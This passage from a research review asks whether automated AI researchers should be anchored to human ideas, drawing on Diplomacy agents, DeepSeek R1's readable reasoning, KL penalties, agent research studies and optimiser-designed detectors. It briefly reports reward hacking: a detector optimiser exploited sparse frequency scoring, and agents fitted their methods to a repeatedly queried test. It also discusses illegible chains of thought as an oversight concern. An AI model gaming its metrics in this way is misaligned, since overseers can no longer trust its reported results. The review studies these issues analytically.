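The values of λ in the two games are not comparable. A Hanabi result can vary by tens of points, while a Diplomacy score is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the same λ imposes a far weaker penalty in Hanabi.

### A tournament with 62 people

Games against other programs are a poor test of whether an anchor helps an agent play with humans. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore built the anchor into training as a penalty and tested the resulting agent with human players.

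The agent Diplodocus learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for departing from a model that imitated human play. The strength of this penalty, λ, varied among the simulated players during training to represent the variety of human players. In real games, Diplodocus still modelled its opponents this way but chose its own moves with a very low λ (0.0001 after the first turn), so its own play was only loosely tied to human play.

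The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained to do as well as possible against the human imitator came sixth, with 23%. DORA, which learned from self-play without human data, came 32nd with 13%, slightly below the 14% that seven evenly matched players would average.

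The agents' scores have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, so, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. It also does not clearly separate Diplodocus from the agent in sixth place. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck.

DORA's method was strong enough to reach superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect self-play leads to a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play has no such guarantee when players need to cooperate, because they can coordinate in many ways and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this with language, since agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly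 not arrive at English and would cooperate poorly with an English speaker, even if they understood each other well.

One agent, DNVI, began by imitating human play and then trained by self-play with no penalty for departing from it. It drifted away from human play and scored 15% in a pool of other agents, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. A penalty throughout training improved scores far more than a human starting point did, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

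These results are stronger evidence for using human data than for behaving like a human. Much of Diplodocus's advantage seems to have come from predicting what people would do, since its own λ was so low. But it still had to make moves that people could interpret. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

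### Paying for readable reasoning

The nearest language-model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded the model for answering maths, coding and logic problems correctly, and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The company skipped the usual stage in which a model copies worked examples, because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

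DeepSeek added two mild anchors when it trained the full model, R1. The model first copied thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. Then, during reward training, it earned an additional

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek's language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, so a 200-word passage with 20 words in the wrong language earns 0.9. This anchors only the form of the reasoning, since a string of random English words would earn the full reward if the target language were English. DeepSeek tested training with and without the reward and found that the reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

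The scores at successive stages of training give some idea of what the first anchor did:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero: reward only | After copying examples | After reward training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

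A model that had only copied examples was much weaker at maths than R1-Zero, which was trained only on rewards. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. Reward training then made up much of the difference. The final model was slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and well ahead in coding, but behind on the other two tests. The stages also differed in their data and in how long the models trained, so the table does not isolate how much performance was lost by copying examples. It does suggest that later training on a reliable reward can undo much of the damage from a weak set of examples.

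### Does unreadable reasoning help?

Keeping reasoning readable would reduce performance more if models were using unreadable text to think better. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, raised this possibility by reporting that R1 and some other models often produced reasoning that people could not follow. On 100 difficult science questions, a language model judge gave R1's reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.3, and a substantial share of the answers scored 7 or more.

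Most of R1's illegibility seems to have come from a fault in how a hosting company ran the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with the same code on a different host. The average illegibility score fell to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. R1 was also more accurate on the new host, where 40.5% of its answers were fully correct, up from 36.6%, and 28.8% were wrong, down from 40.3%. In the original data, 42 of the 60 least legible attempts ended in a wrong answer. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so the fault was probably something else in the first host's setup.

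Jozdien found the new result convincing and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. The judge had also marked some reasoning as illegible when it was merely hard to follow. But Jozdien pointed out that unreadable text could still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more. Another test in the paper, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy. More legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

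The rerun therefore removes a reason to think that readable reasoning reduces performance, but it covers only R1, a model from early 2025. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that OpenAI's models have produced illegible reasoning and that it has been difficult to reproduce in open models. The rerun's result may not hold for the models that automated researchers now use.

A more recent result suggests that good examples can make later reward training more useful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether another system can use that reasoning to reach the same answer. Outcome rewards alone did not reliably produce either property, but both improved during reward training when the model had first learned from examples. Measuring these properties comes closer to measuring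 legibility than counting English words does, although the second concerns whether an AI system can follow the reasoning. Neither shows whether a human reviewer would find an error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* addresses the related goal of ensuring that weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones.

### Recipes with and without a KL penalty

Comparing training recipes with and without the KL penalty rarely shows how much performance the penalty loses, because the recipes usually differ in other ways too. *DAPO* drops the penalty. Its model scored 50 on AIME, compared with 47 for a DeepSeek model trained from the same base for twice as many steps. A simpler version of DAPO's method scored 30, and the paper accounts for the improvement by adding five changes one at a time, which raised the score to 36, 38, 41, 42 and 50. Removing the KL penalty is not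 one of the five, so the scores show that a model can do well without the penalty but not that removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a later recipe for models that reason at great length, follows DAPO in leaving the penalty out.

DAPO keeps a different restraint, called clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, so clipping discourages unlikely choices more than likely ones. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, and its score rose from 36 to 38. But clipping limits change only relative to a recent version of the model, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. At 20% per update, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to over 0.5 in 22 updates.

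DeepSeek kept the KL penalty for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, or about 26 times over 10,400 steps. A penalty this weak, towards a model this recent, can slow a change but hardly prevent one, so DeepSeek's approach may differ little from DAPO's in practice. ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, also keeps the penalty and resets the reference.

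The best comparison of fixed and moving anchors comes from training with a reward model learned from human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a penalty that stayed attached to the original model but weakened on a schedule, chosen so that both methods would in theory reach the same result. Weakening the penalty was clearly better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference was better still. They suggest that resets keep each new stage of training near the outputs that the reward model scored accurately in the previous stage. This resembles the result in Hanabi, where the anchor helped because it kept the program close to situations that its other components could evaluate.

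The drawback for an automated researcher is gradual drift, as in the earlier three-design example. After 26 resets, little of the original anchor to human examples may remain.

### What determines the cost

The quality of the examples matters most when copying is the main source of skill. The Hanabi imitator copied people's bad moves. DeepSeek argues that solutions written by people often leave out the explicit reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. Research papers, similarly, seldom record the failed attempts that led to a result. Research also has far fewer examples to learn from than chess. Each Maia network learned from about 10 million games, while Goel and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 machine-learning papers. An imitator of research decisions would probably be less accurate than Maia, and keeping a system close to its predictions would lose more performance for the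 same real resemblance to human researchers.

An anchor also reduces performance more when the best solution is far from human practice. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a system changes but not in which direction. It therefore discourages a brilliant method as much as a form of cheating that is equally rare in the reference.

The performance lost depends on both the strength of the penalty and how rarely people would choose the better method. In the running example, the system chooses between the human-like variation that scores 74 and the unexplained method that scores 78. If people would choose the unexplained method once in a thousand times, a perfectly trained system picks it half the time when the penalty is about 0.58 benchmark points per nat. If people would choose it only once in a million times, the penalty has to fall to about 0.29 before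 the system picks it half the time. With the penalty still at 0.58, the system would almost never pick this rarer method, and the anchor would lower the expected score by nearly the full four points. The loss can therefore be close to zero over a wide range of penalties and then rise to its maximum over a fairly narrow range, which makes it risky to reuse a penalty setting from one research problem on another.

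Anchoring can improve performance where the system's score is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. This reason for anchoring applies to research better than the others do, because a benchmark or learned judge is also more likely to be wrong about a method unlike those its designers had in mind. An anchored system might therefore score lower on the benchmark but do better research. Results from chess and Go don't help settle this, because the rules of those games identify the winner correctly however strange the moves were.

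The advantage of playing with people carries over to research only in part. A benchmark score doesn't depend on whether anybody understands the method, so an anchor can only look like a disadvantage when the benchmark is the sole measure of success. But researchers eventually have to check the method, apply it to other models and build on it. If success meant what a mixed team of people and AI systems achieved in a year, an anchor might do more good than harm, as it did in Diplomacy. This is still a conjecture. The Diplodocus results also suggest that the anchor on the system's own choices might not need to be strong. An automated researcher could use human examples to predict what its colleagues would understand and still be fairly free to choose its own methods.

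## Do automated researchers do worse when held to human ideas?

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 come closest to measuring how anchoring automated researchers to human ideas would affect their performance. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, but agents that had to follow a fixed workflow or a list of ready-made ideas did worse. Neither study penalised agents for moving away from human ideas, so the effect of a lasting anchor is still unknown. Other studies find that automated researchers already stay closer to published work than human researchers do, which complicates the question.

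### Broad directions and fixed steps

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a weak teacher, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and a strong student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The agents had to train the student using only the teacher's unreliable judgements, and their score was

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

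where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that reached 75% would score 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the researchers were not inventing new methods, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Anthropic model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

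Agents could score high with familiar methods. One method that scored 0.93 built on a published technique for finding a truth-tracking direction inside a model. Overlap Density, which the team describes as alien, scored 0.75. A third method, which a person could easily have thought of, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on everything at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, about three times the researchers' best. On this problem, anchoring the agents to familiar techniques might have lowered their scores only a little. Limiting them to what the researchers expected to work would have lowered scores more, because the agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

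Some human guidance helped. The agents improved faster and finished with a higher score when the team assigned each one a distinct but deliberately vague direction. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon settled on the same few, such as self-training, in which a model trains on labels it produced.

The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. In one arrangement, they had to propose ideas, write a plan, code it, run a quick test, train fully and then analyse the results. They did better without a workflow, because the fixed steps pushed them into full training before they had used small experiments to test the hypothesis behind an idea. In another, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and performance fell sharply. The pool was heavily concentrated in a few directions, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

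These last two findings come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale. The ready-made ideas also came from a model, so the findings show that committing to a plan early leads to worse results, whoever wrote the plan. Still, an anchor that made agents copy the order in which people do research would probably have a similar effect.

The two Anthropic studies found different trends in complexity. In the weak-to-strong study, the methods' complexity eventually levelled off while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues, who studied ten alignment failures, had a model rate each method's complexity from 1 to 100 and found that it rose throughout the runs for every failure. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Much of the complexity may therefore have built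 up because the agents kept adding to earlier methods. If so, preferring simpler methods might not lower scores much.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To test human ideas in the same study, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance, combined across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method scored zero if any benchmark did not improve or if the method damaged the model's general abilities.

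Chen and colleagues first implemented each human idea as written. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. But the human researchers had one attempt each and saw no results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The team does not treat this as a direct comparison.

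The automated researchers then started from one human idea in each of 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 other runs on the same failures. The two groups of runs reached similar scores.

This experiment tests the effect of a human starting point, not of a lasting penalty. The prompt describes the human idea as "the starting point and the thing to beat, not a cage", and agents could abandon it for something better once they had implemented it and given it a fair trial. From then on, the agents in both groups pursued the same score, which did not favour the human idea. A KL penalty would have continued to penalise every departure from it. In Diplomacy, the agent that started from human play and then trained without a penalty drifted away from human play, and these agents were free to drift from the human idea in the same way.

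Both groups read a survey of published methods before they began, so the experiment doesn't compare human ideas with no human ideas. In a separate test on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), removing the survey lowered the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, but it suggests the agents relied on human research even when they did not need a particular researcher's idea.

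The agents often arrived at ideas similar to the human ones anyway. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. When a human idea is close to what an agent would have tried on its own, starting from it does little harm to performance. The result is weaker evidence about problems whose best solution is far from anything in the literature.

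Starting from several human ideas did not help either. The team tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each group of five agents started from no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, and the team ran each setup seven times. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety in bits, from 0 when all recent methods belong to one family to 3 when all eight families are equally common. Groups with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and groups with one idea at 1.5, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of group were near 0.4 bits. The groups with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

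This may explain why assigned directions helped in one study but not in the other. The weak-to-strong agents kept exploring different approaches, while the agents working on jailbreaks soon converged. Variety may also matter less on some problems, since Chen and colleagues found no link between how broad a search was and how well it scored across the ten failures.

### Rewarding surprise

Chen and colleagues also pushed agents away from familiar methods. They reran the search on sycophancy and on power seeking, but let an agent train a method only if a language model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The model looked for earlier work and judged whether a researcher would predictably have come up with the idea.

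The filter raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' winning methods without the filter were about as conventional as the human ideas. The filtered search did better than the ordinary one on the sycophancy benchmark and equally well on the power-seeking benchmark.

An independent audit gave mixed results. It used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds simulated conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The novel method for power seeking made the model much safer than the ordinary method did. The novel method for sycophancy scored higher than the ordinary method on the benchmarks, but in the audit it left the model less safe than the ordinary method did, and barely safer than the untrained model. The model had apparently learned something that helped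 on the benchmarks but not in open conversation.

An anchor might have prevented the sycophancy failure, but might also have ruled out the better power-seeking method. The experiment included only two filtered searches, too few to show which outcome is more common.

### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) do the opposite of anchoring by making unfamiliarity part of the search objective. They look for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. Their method separates these two properties, which a single resemblance score would mix.

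A language model broke 16,068 papers about language models into short descriptions of techniques. The team then grouped similar descriptions into 273 "idea atoms", reusable building blocks such as a training objective or a way of evaluating a model. A research direction is a set of atoms, usually three.

One model then scores how coherent a set of atoms is. It learns to predict which atoms appear together in a paper, and the score is the average log probability it gives to the atoms in the set. A set scores well if it looks like the contents of a real paper.

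A second model scores availability, meaning how well placed existing researchers are to produce the combination. It learns from authors' past work which atoms tend to appear together in one person's research. For a new combination, it finds the authors whose work fits best and takes the median of their similarity scores. Using the median prevents one unusually wide-ranging author from making a combination look available to a whole community.

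After putting both scores on a common scale, the team ranks combinations by

(1 − β) × coherence − β × availability

At β = 0, the search picks whatever looks most like a published paper. As β rises, it increasingly prefers combinations that nobody is well placed to think of. For example, suppose a familiar combination has a coherence of 2 and an availability of 1.5, an unusual one has 1 and −1, and a nearly meaningless one has −2 and −2. The familiar combination ranks first when β is below about 0.29, the unusual one when β is between about 0.29 and 0.75, and the nearly meaningless one when β is above 0.75.

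This objective's availability term penalises ideas that resemble what particular researchers would do next, but its coherence term still rewards resemblance to human papers. Without the coherence term, the search would produce nonsense.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, ranked all 1.14 million possible combinations of three atoms, and checked the top 10,000 against the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers. Of those 2,424, 1,411 were new, meaning no earlier paper in the collection had used the three atoms together. A random 10,000 would have included about 21 of the 2,424, including 12 new ones.

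| β | 2025 combinations found | Compared with chance | New combinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 |

With coherence alone, the search found 72% of the 2025 combinations that had appeared before but only 2% of the new ones. More than half of what researchers published that year was new. A model of what papers usually look like therefore predicts the routine part of human research well but the rest poorly. Putting some weight on unavailability helped the search find more of the new combinations, but with too much weight, at β = 0.6, it did only slightly better than chance.

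The test favors combinations that people pursued within a year, so it can't identify good directions that everyone continued to overlook. To assess those, the team had ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science each judge one idea from each of four sources. The alien ideas, selected with β = 0.7, and ideas whose atoms Claude had chosen both averaged 4.03 for overall quality. Random combinations averaged 3.75, and ideas from Google's Gemini averaged 3.68. The alien ideas were rated highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude's for coherence and promise.

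Forty ratings are too few to separate scores this close. The same version of Claude also wrote up every idea, including the random ones, and its fluent prose may have hidden differences between the underlying combinations. Two of the researchers also have a commercial interest, since they co-founded Tiptree Systems, which funded the work and develops research-discovery tools.

The evidence that alien ideas are more varied is stronger. The estimated effective number of distinct ideas was 225 for 300 alien ideas and 57 for 300 ideas that Claude chose in separate calls. Claude's figure rose to 198 when it could see all its choices at once, so much of the repetition came from asking for one idea at a time.

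The team also ran ten ideas from each source through an automated research system, which refined them, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ideas were initially about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its final reports were. None of the alien ideas shifted toward interpretability. Ten ideas is a small sample, but the change suggests that an automated researcher can return to popular topics as it works, even without being rewarded for it.

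### Scoring an agent against a human paper

Automated researchers may return to popular topics by themselves, but Si and colleagues found that the agents' decisions did not resemble human ones. They used AutoHRS, their method for comparing an agent's decisions with those in 152 conference papers. At each stage, a language model turns the human version into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and people remove the vague ones. Another model then gives the agent's version 1 point for each full match, half a point for a partial match and nothing for a miss.

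In the final score for research ideas, the problem counts for 20%, the gap in earlier work and the motivation for 25% each, and the method for 30%. An idea that matches 80% of the human team's problem, 30% of the gap, 20% of the motivation and 10% of the method scores about 0.32. Such an idea addresses nearly the same problem with a quite different method.

Even the agents' best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average, fully matching the human idea on 42% of the questions about the problem but only 12% of those about the method. The average across all their ideas was only 0.15. The experiment plans scored 0.36 and agreed with the human plans more on what the experiments were meant to show than on how to run them. Only the finished papers, at 0.65, came fairly close to the human ones.

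The scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements on a sample of 20 examples (correlations of 0.64 to 0.70). These correlations may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the weights to maximise that agreement. A larger problem is that the team did not give the same references to a second group of human researchers, who would presumably also have missed much of the first group's idea. A score of 0.29 therefore need not mean that an idea is unlike human work.

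There is clearer evidence that the agents and humans built their ideas differently. A language model classified 78.4% of the agents' ideas as recombinations of elements from papers the agent had just read. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 17 of the 20 agent ideas fit this description, and none of the corresponding human ideas did.

### Ideas that cluster together

Much larger studies have found the same habit. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked them to propose a new idea. Another model sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap they addressed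 and the kind of contribution they made.

Human researchers set out to connect separate lines of work in 12.1% of the papers, while the models did so in 47.1% to 64.2% of their ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main contribution of 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. When the team reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the ideas from two representative models and 2% of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to "replace" something, usually one faulty part of an existing method.

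More reasoning and more reading did not bring the models closer to the human pattern. With extended reasoning, one small model's share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and a stronger model's rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Both models that read summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved further from the human pattern.

The task may account for some of the difference, because the models had to look for gaps across a group of papers, which encourages connecting them. However, the preference persisted when the team changed the wording. The human researchers could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of practical knowledge, while the models had only a short reading list.

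Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured the spread of ideas more directly. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas with five ideation methods and five language models, starting each idea from five related papers. They then used a text model to map the ideas and papers to points, with similar texts close together. Two AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for two human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The AI ideas were more tightly grouped in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

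The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that built on the same work. Part of that gap may arise because a human paper counted if it cited just one of the five starting papers, while the agents had all five in front of them. But the agents were told to be novel, and one set of instructions called for ideas unlike anything seen before. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas addressed a question absent from the starting papers, although 90.4% introduced a new method. Most of the models were fairly small, but the ideas from the largest, GPT-5.4, were the most tightly grouped.

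Staying near the literature might be sensible if automated researchers do their best work there, and there is some evidence from economics that they do. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, had a language model compare pairs of papers in a tournament, and used 1.7 million economics abstracts to measure how crowded the area around each paper was. Among AI-written papers, one standard deviation more crowding went with a rating 45 points higher, enough to win about 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal paper. Among human papers, the link was small and uncertain.

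The sample had only 41 human papers, which is too few to firmly establish that the two groups differ. The judge may also prefer familiar topics. If the effect is real, anchoring automated research to well-studied areas could raise its average quality but keep it away from areas where few people have worked.

### Typical work and expert decisions

AI ideas stay closer to human papers than new human work does, yet they score poorly for resemblance to human decisions. These findings can both be true because the studies compared AI ideas with different human work. Suppose five papers sit close together on a map of ideas. A human team reads them and moves some distance away from the middle, while an agent proposes a blend that stays there. The agent's idea is closer to the five papers than the team's is, but it is as far from the team's idea as the team moved.

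An agent can therefore produce ideas typical of the literature without deciding as an expert would, since an expert uses past work to choose what to study next. Tang and Yang compared ideas with the papers the agents had read, while Si and colleagues compared them with what a human team did after reading, so an agent can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

The designer of an anchor has to choose between these targets, which can push a system in opposite directions. If the reward measures how close an idea is to existing papers, an agent can easily earn it by blending those papers. The agents already blend papers too often, so the anchor would probably make their ideas more similar to each other.

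A discriminator trained to separate human ideas from machine ideas would do the reverse. In Chen, Zhao and Cohan's data, "integrate" was the main verb in 2.35% of human ideas and 34.2% of the two models' ideas, while "replace" was the main verb in 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models'. If a perfect discriminator were given only the verb, the earlier formula H / (H + P) would give 0.06 for "integrate" and 0.91 for "replace", so the agent would learn to combine less and replace more.

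That would correct the overall mix of ideas, but not necessarily the individual decisions. An agent could match the human proportion exactly by replacing a randomly chosen component in 9% of its proposals, whereas a human team that replaces a component has usually noticed that it is failing. Rewarding that kind of judgement requires comparing the agent's choice with what an expert would do given the same problem and evidence. The anchor then needs examples that record the situation as well as the choice, and published papers seldom record both.

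The two targets would probably also affect scores differently. Anchoring to typical work needs only a collection of papers and may reduce scores very little, since automated researchers already work near the literature. For the same reason, it would give reviewers little they don't already have. Anchoring to expert decisions would change the agents' behaviour much more, and nobody has measured whether their results would get better or worse. Si and colleagues recommend that future systems decide more like human researchers, but their study did not test whether this improves the research. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, human researchers' untested ideas scored below what the agents eventually found.

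People can also influence an agent's decisions by choosing its research direction, without adding anything to its reward. Si and colleagues described the direction at four levels of detail, from a broad field to a narrow topic, and the agents' ideas became more like the human team's each time the direction was narrowed. Some of that increase is automatic, because a narrower topic leaves fewer ideas to choose from. In the weak-to-strong study, distinct but vague directions improved performance, while specific ideas written in advance reduced it. The most useful level of detail may lie between vague directions and specific ideas, but no study has yet varied the level of detail while measuring both resemblance and performance.

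## Can designs unlike any human's be understood afterwards?

An anchor would matter less if people could let a search run freely and work out afterwards why its best design succeeds. Several automated tools have produced designs that experts could not follow at first. The experts later explained some of them, usually by cutting a design down until they recognised its parts, which could take months. Designs made of mirrors and lasers, or of lines of code, have been easier to explain than patterns of tiny metal squares or the weights of a neural network.

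### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects ripples in space-time by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the beams that return. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes Urania, a program that searches for better layouts. It starts from a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) surrounded by four more mirrors. A five-by-five grid has up to 463 adjustable numbers, including reflectivities, laser powers and distances. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can change the layout by adjusting these numbers.

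Urania's objective rewards sensitivity and penalises designs that would put too much light through a component or onto a detector. It gives no credit for resembling LIGO. For a fair comparison, the team tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, for each kind of signal. A design that beats the tuned Voyager must therefore have a better layout as well as better settings.

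| Signal | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the first stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These are peak gains; averaged over the target frequencies, the best supernova design improved sensitivity by a factor of 1.6 and the best neutron-star design by a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space. All these figures come from simulation, and according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, nobody has yet built any of the designs.

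In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and lacked symmetry. Even after cleaning them up, the researchers took months to understand how one design worked. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the detector, probably to reduce quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that this insight would have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start, which is less than the peak gains in simulations.

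The researchers analyzed the designs in stages. A program first removed every component and distance that barely affected sensitivity, including most of the lasers. The team then shortened long cavities (spaces where light bounces between mirrors) and replaced each group of mirrors that acted as one with a single mirror. Finally, they looked for arrangements they already knew.

Most of the designs they investigated pumped laser light into the arms from the side, instead of splitting one beam at the corner. This layout looks odd but responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, with one less thing to control. The design for detecting many kinds of source needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. It also uses a three-kilometre filter cavity, similar to the one in a known proposal for cancelling quantum noise, but returns a little of the light to the main instrument,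 which raises sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

The supernova design puts ten-gram mirrors in a short cavity where light can move them. To find out whether this movement mattered, the team simulated the design with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold but the noise only slightly. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new generalisation of the "optical spring", an effect physicists had already studied in LIGO's layout.

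The third design they explained, for neutron-star mergers, was the least intuitive. They simplified its layout enough to follow, which halved its sensitivity. The explanation therefore applies to a weaker design than the one the search found, and some of the original's advantage may come from the parts they removed.

Simplification also exposed unacceptably high thermal noise, caused by tiny movements in the mirror coatings, so the team raised the minimum cavity length from ten centimetres to five metres and optimised the simplified designs again. Earlier, they had caught a form of reward hacking. When the program scored sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it often produced detectors with very narrow peaks at those frequencies.

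The three explained designs are a small share of the more than 50 in the public collection. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's 2025 announcement of the work's publication, says that many of the program's tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers. Some of the explanations are also imprecise. Caltech's summary attributes the gain of the design for many kinds of source to an internal recycling arrangement that widens its frequency range, while the paper emphasises the filter cavity and the returned light. The two accounts may be compatible, but they would lead a reader to expect different results from changing the filter cavity.

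### One program for a family of experiments

Krenn had met the same problem on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that in 2016 a program called MELVIN proposed a quantum experiment that made so little sense that Krenn suspected a bug. Years later, Krenn's student Sören Arlt used another program to look for a way to entangle two particles, so that they share a single quantum state, even though they had never interacted. The layout looked nothing like the one physicists had used since 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. But it was simpler than the human design and used ideas from a separate field, the study of interference between many photons. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and showed that it did.

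In that case, people had to work out the principle from a single finished layout. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write the principle as a short Python program with a variable N. Running the program with a larger N produces the layout for a larger experiment. They compare it to a program that draws a polygon with any number of sides by repeating "draw a line, then turn by 360/N degrees". That program shows what all regular polygons have in common more clearly than a drawing of a heptagon does.

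The team trained the model on 56 million randomly generated programs, not on human designs. They calculated the quantum states that each program would produce at its three smallest sizes, and trained the model to work backwards from the states to the program. They then gave the model the first three states in each of 20 families of quantum states that physicists had already found interesting. For each family, the model wrote between 800 and 2,500 programs in four hours.

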